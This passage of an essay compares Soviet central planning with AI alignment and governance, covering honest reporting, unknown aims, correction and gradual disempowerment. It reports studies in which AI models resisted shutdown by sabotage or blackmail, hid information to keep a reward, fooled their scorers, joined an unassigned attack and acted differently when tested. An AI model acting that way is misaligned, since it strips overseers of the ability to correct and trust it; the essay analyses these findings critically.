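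Contracts between people still work fairly well because law and custom fill many of the gaps. Few buyers would expect to pay for rotten peas, even if the contract doesn't mention rot. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to learn to fill gaps as people do. Today's language models probably do this much better than the boat-racing system, since they have learned from a huge amount of writing about what people expect.

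The officials in Chelyabinsk who accepted apartment blocks without roofs knew what a roof was for, but they had a reason to accept the buildings anyway. Similarly, an AI system that understands what people meant will fill the gaps in their instructions properly only if it also aims to do what they meant.

### Honest reports

Planners relied on managers who could gain by misreporting, while an AI developer relies partly on human raters, who may miss mistakes, and partly on the model's reports on its own work.

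An AI developer has some big advantages over Gosplan. The developer can run the same model thousands of times, whereas Gosplan couldn't make a factory repeat a year with one detail changed. If a model gives a false report on one task in 1,000, checking 100 tasks at random gives the developer about a 10 percent chance of finding a false report, and checking 3,000 gives about a 95 percent chance. Sending inspectors to 3,000 factories would be expensive, but software can do much of the checking for an AI model.

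These odds hold only if the model behaves the same way whether or not anyone is checking. If it can recognize a test, thousands of tests may find nothing. Surprise checks of real work are better, for the same reason that Glushkov had inspectors try the doors of randomly chosen rooms.

*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) points out that existing measures of alignment work only after the fact, so people count a system as aligned until it misbehaves. It argues that this isn't good enough for an AI that makes government policy, because one bad decision could outweigh all the benefits. It calls for the system's objective to be clear and verifiable in advance.

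In an economy planned by AI, factories would have to tell the AI honestly what they had, and the AI would have to tell the public honestly what it was doing. Better AI would probably help to catch false reports from factories. But it could make honest reporting to the public harder if the planning became too complicated for people to follow, as it did with Asimov's Machines.

### Aims that nobody wrote down

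The comparison between planning software and modern AI is weakest on the optimizer's own aims. A linear program has only the objective somebody wrote into it. If it produces a bad plan, the fault is in the objective, the constraints, the data or the code, and a person can inspect all of these. Cyberstride did even less, since it only raised an alarm when a factory's figures changed.

People can also check a linear program's answer without trusting the software that found it. In the pump workshop, the best plan made 72 pumps, and the shadow prices were three quarters of a pump for a casing and one quarter for a cover. At those prices, an hour on machine A can produce parts worth at most 6 pumps, and an hour on machine B at most 3. Both machines run for 8 hours, so no plan can make more than:

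8 × 6 + 8 × 3 = 72 pumps

Anyone who can multiply can confirm that the workshop has no better plan, even if an AI with strange aims suggested this one.

A trained model is different because nobody writes its aims down directly. Hadfield and Koh describe how developers first train a model to predict the next word in a text, then adjust it with human ratings, written principles or rewards for completing tasks. These steps change billions of numbers whose meaning is still largely unknown. The resulting models may be optimizers, but "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". In one experiment that Hadfield and Koh cite, researchers trained a model to write code with security flaws, and it also began to give dangerous advice on unrelated subjects, such as suggesting that a user with marriage troubles hire an assassin.

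METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI's agents tried to fool the software scoring them and joined an attack on another company that they recognized as outside their assigned tasks. Although no one had told the agents to attack another company, their behavior could be an extreme case of chasing a score, and doesn't by itself show that they had lasting goals of their own.

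Like trained models and unlike linear programs, Soviet managers had their own aims. Planners could at least guess that a manager wanted a bonus, a promotion and a quiet life, and they designed the 1971 bonus formula accordingly. It's much harder to design incentives for a system whose aims are unknown.

Planners could limit this danger by using AI to search for plans and simpler software to check them. That would work best for a problem like the pump workshop, where everyone agrees on the data. It wouldn't be enough for Sandbu's proposal, in which AI would also predict what people want or need, because a plan based on a false forecast of demand could pass every arithmetic check.

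### Correcting it in time

Since no reward or plan is complete, people have to be able to change it later. Economists study a version of this called planned renegotiation, in which both sides leave parts of a contract open until they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that an AI system that expects its designers to rewrite its reward may withhold information to keep the old one. The ratchet effect gave Soviet managers a similar reason to hide what their factories could do.

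An AI system might also resist more directly. Hadfield and Koh cite 2025 experiments in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, and an Anthropic model tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. These experiments show that developers can't assume a model will accept correction, though they give little evidence of how often models would resist in ordinary use.

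A developer can restore last month's version of a model, which nobody could do with a ministry. Turning off an AI planner would be harder because the economy would depend on it. If one AI system placed every bakery's flour orders, shutting it down would leave the mills without instructions. The bakeries would need another way to order flour and would need to practise using it before an emergency.

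Speed is another difficulty. Edelman, Tan and colleagues point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that elections and regulation take years or decades to respond, while technology changes much faster. Samothrakis wanted a computer to recalculate the plan every night. A citizens' jury that met every three months would face about 90 new plans at each meeting. It could set rules for the planner and examine a few decisions, but not all of them.

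People can also lose control even when no machine resists them. Cybersyn's staff, not its software, dropped the delay that was meant to protect the factories' autonomy.

### A planner that doesn't need workers

An AI that always obeyed would be easy to correct, but only for whoever was entitled to give it orders. The Soviet leadership needed many managers, officials and police officers to carry out its orders, and some of them ignored or softened the worst orders. A ruler with obedient AI systems would need far fewer people to do this work.

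Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. People influence institutions openly by voting or choosing what to buy, and less visibly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP. If AI replaces most workers and officials, much of this influence could disappear even if every AI system does what its owner wants.

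Their main real-world evidence is rentier states, which get much of their revenue from sources such as oil. These governments depend less on taxes, so they can more easily ignore their citizens. They can also use the revenue to keep the army and the elite loyal. The evidence is suggestive, though many other things affect how a country is governed. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, but it already had strong institutions and kept taxing its citizens.

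The argument applies naturally to a planned economy. Suppose a planner controls output worth 100, and a general strike would cut it to 40. The planner would be better off granting any demand that cost less than 60. If robots did all the work, the same strike would not reduce output. People might still vote, but they would have lost one way to make a government respect the result.

People would also depend on the planner for everything they consumed. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden. A government might pay everyone an income to replace lost wages, which would solve an economic problem but make people more dependent on the government and give it economic leverage over them. Public ownership of the robots doesn't remove this leverage, because somebody still has to run the payments.

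Being needed has never been enough to protect people. Stalin's government needed farmers, but its policies starved millions of them. Democracies, on the other hand, support many people who can't work, although most of them can vote or have relatives who do. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies have done abhorrent things while relying on human labour, but they argue that this reliance has set some limit on how badly a society can treat people before it stops functioning.

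Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse. Jedlička expects people to see what is happening, organize and fight back, leading to conflict instead of the slow drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe. This is a good objection to treating the outcome as likely by default. China's request in October 2026 that officials slow down automation in industries with many workers is an example of a government pushing back. But a government has more reason to worry about unemployed workers while it still needs the employed ones, so resistance would be most effective early on. Kulveit and colleagues do consider such resistance, and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion against it.

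### Would a post-growth economy be safer?

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, put more of the blame on the economy's purpose. They favour a post-growth economy, in which rich countries stop pursuing a higher GDP and aim to provide enough for everyone within environmental limits. They argue that AI developed in an economy devoted to endless growth is likely to pursue growth too, at people's expense. In a post-growth economy, AI laboratories would have less reason to race each other, and they could become publicly owned or non-profit.

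They also see a possible route to democratic socialism. Advanced AI might understand people's needs well enough to allocate many things without prices, through free public services. It would propose fair and sustainable policies, which people would discuss and decide on by direct vote.

A central part of the proposal is to replace optimizing with satisficing, which means meeting several needs well enough without pushing any one goal to an extreme. This should prevent some disasters, because an AI told to provide enough paper clips has less reason to turn the whole world into them than one told to make as many as possible.

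Satisficing still requires someone to decide what is enough. Suppose the housing board from the discussion of Benanav requires at least 450 homes, at least 50 square metres each, and at most 10,000 tons of carbon. The refitted buildings and the converted offices both pass, although the offices are worse in every respect. If the board raises the minimum to 480 homes, only the refitted buildings pass. The thresholds can therefore decide the outcome, just as weights do. O'Neill and colleagues say that satisficing involves more than finding any plan that meets the minimum, but they don't give a rule for choosing among the plans that do.

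People can game a threshold too, as Soviet managers did when they claimed just enough output to reach 100 percent of the plan.

A sensible goal also doesn't solve the problem Kulveit and colleagues raise. A planner who wanted enough for everyone could stop needing workers just as a profit-seeking company could. O'Neill and colleagues would guarantee people jobs, such as caring for others or restoring the environment. These jobs could give people income and purpose, but would give them little bargaining power if the planner didn't need their work.

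Their preference for "tool AI", specialized systems that people use to solve particular problems, is a better answer. If people still make the decisions, the economy still depends on their judgement. But a country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that hands decisions to AI. O'Neill and colleagues suggest developing AI through an international body similar to CERN, the European physics laboratory. That might reduce the competitive pressure, but only if the leading countries joined.

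The argument that a post-growth economy would be safer is plausible but untested. Removing private profit isn't enough to end the pursuit of growth, since Soviet planners pursued it too.

### Markets and firms also optimize poor measures

Supporters of planning can fairly reply that these problems are not unique to planners. Edelman and colleagues describe someone who goes online for meaningful connection. The software that recommends posts measures this as engagement, the company counts it as daily users, and investors see it as quarterly revenue. Each measure leaves out more of what the person wanted. Fernández Salguero complains that people often judge one system by its ideal theory and the other by its historical failures, although the scoring in Fernández Salguero's own simulation favoured the planner.

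Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that, in theory, even a perfectly competitive market maximizes a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, in which people who start with few resources get little weight.

Competition doesn't guarantee that AI will serve people either. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some "mutant" machines tend to copy themselves faster than the rest. If buyers can't reliably tell mutants from useful machines, the mutants spread until the whole economy consists of machines making machines and human consumption falls to zero. The model is very simple and isn't a forecast, but it shows that a market can fail this way without a planner or any single AI system in control.

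One important advantage of markets is that people can often go elsewhere. Steingrüber and Baum discuss an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat because of the values its designers gave it. They argue that this isn't coercion if the user can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop. It might be coercion if everyone had to use that assistant to buy food.

By this test, a bad measure at one bakery is much less serious than the same measure in a national plan. But a dominant company can leave people with as little choice as a planner does, and a planned economy can preserve some choice by having several suppliers. Switching suppliers also doesn't help with harms that fall on everyone, such as a polluted river.

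### Can democracy choose the goal?

Another reply is that an AI or a planner would have the right goal if the public chose it. Steingrüber and Baum think this could help with the normative problem but would leave the technical one. Voters can choose a reasonable goal without providing a good way to measure it. If they voted for shorter hospital waiting times, for example, a planner could reduce the recorded wait by making it harder to join the list.

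Democracy doesn't fully solve the normative problem either. People have to agree on voting rules before they can vote, and some may reasonably reject those rules. Steingrüber and Baum call this a bootstrapping problem. They also worry that people with very different values will agree on only a few vague principles. Whoever filled in the details could then impose their own values.

Some supporters of democracy argue that large groups make better decisions than experts. Condorcet's jury theorem gives conditions under which this is true. If 101 people vote on a question with a right answer, and each has a 60 percent chance of getting it right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If each has a 40 percent chance, that falls to about 2 percent.

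The theorem also assumes that people make up their minds independently. If all 101 voters always followed the same chatbot's advice, their vote would be no more reliable than the chatbot. An AI planner that also explained the options to voters could therefore weaken the public's ability to correct it. This is another reason to give voters independent summaries, as with Benanav's Data Matrix.

Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgement with public participation and adding safeguards against AI monopolies. For the waiting list, doctors could help choose what to measure, and patients could report that the clinic had turned them away. Voters don't have to start with a perfect measure if they can find out when the one they have is failing and make the planner change it.
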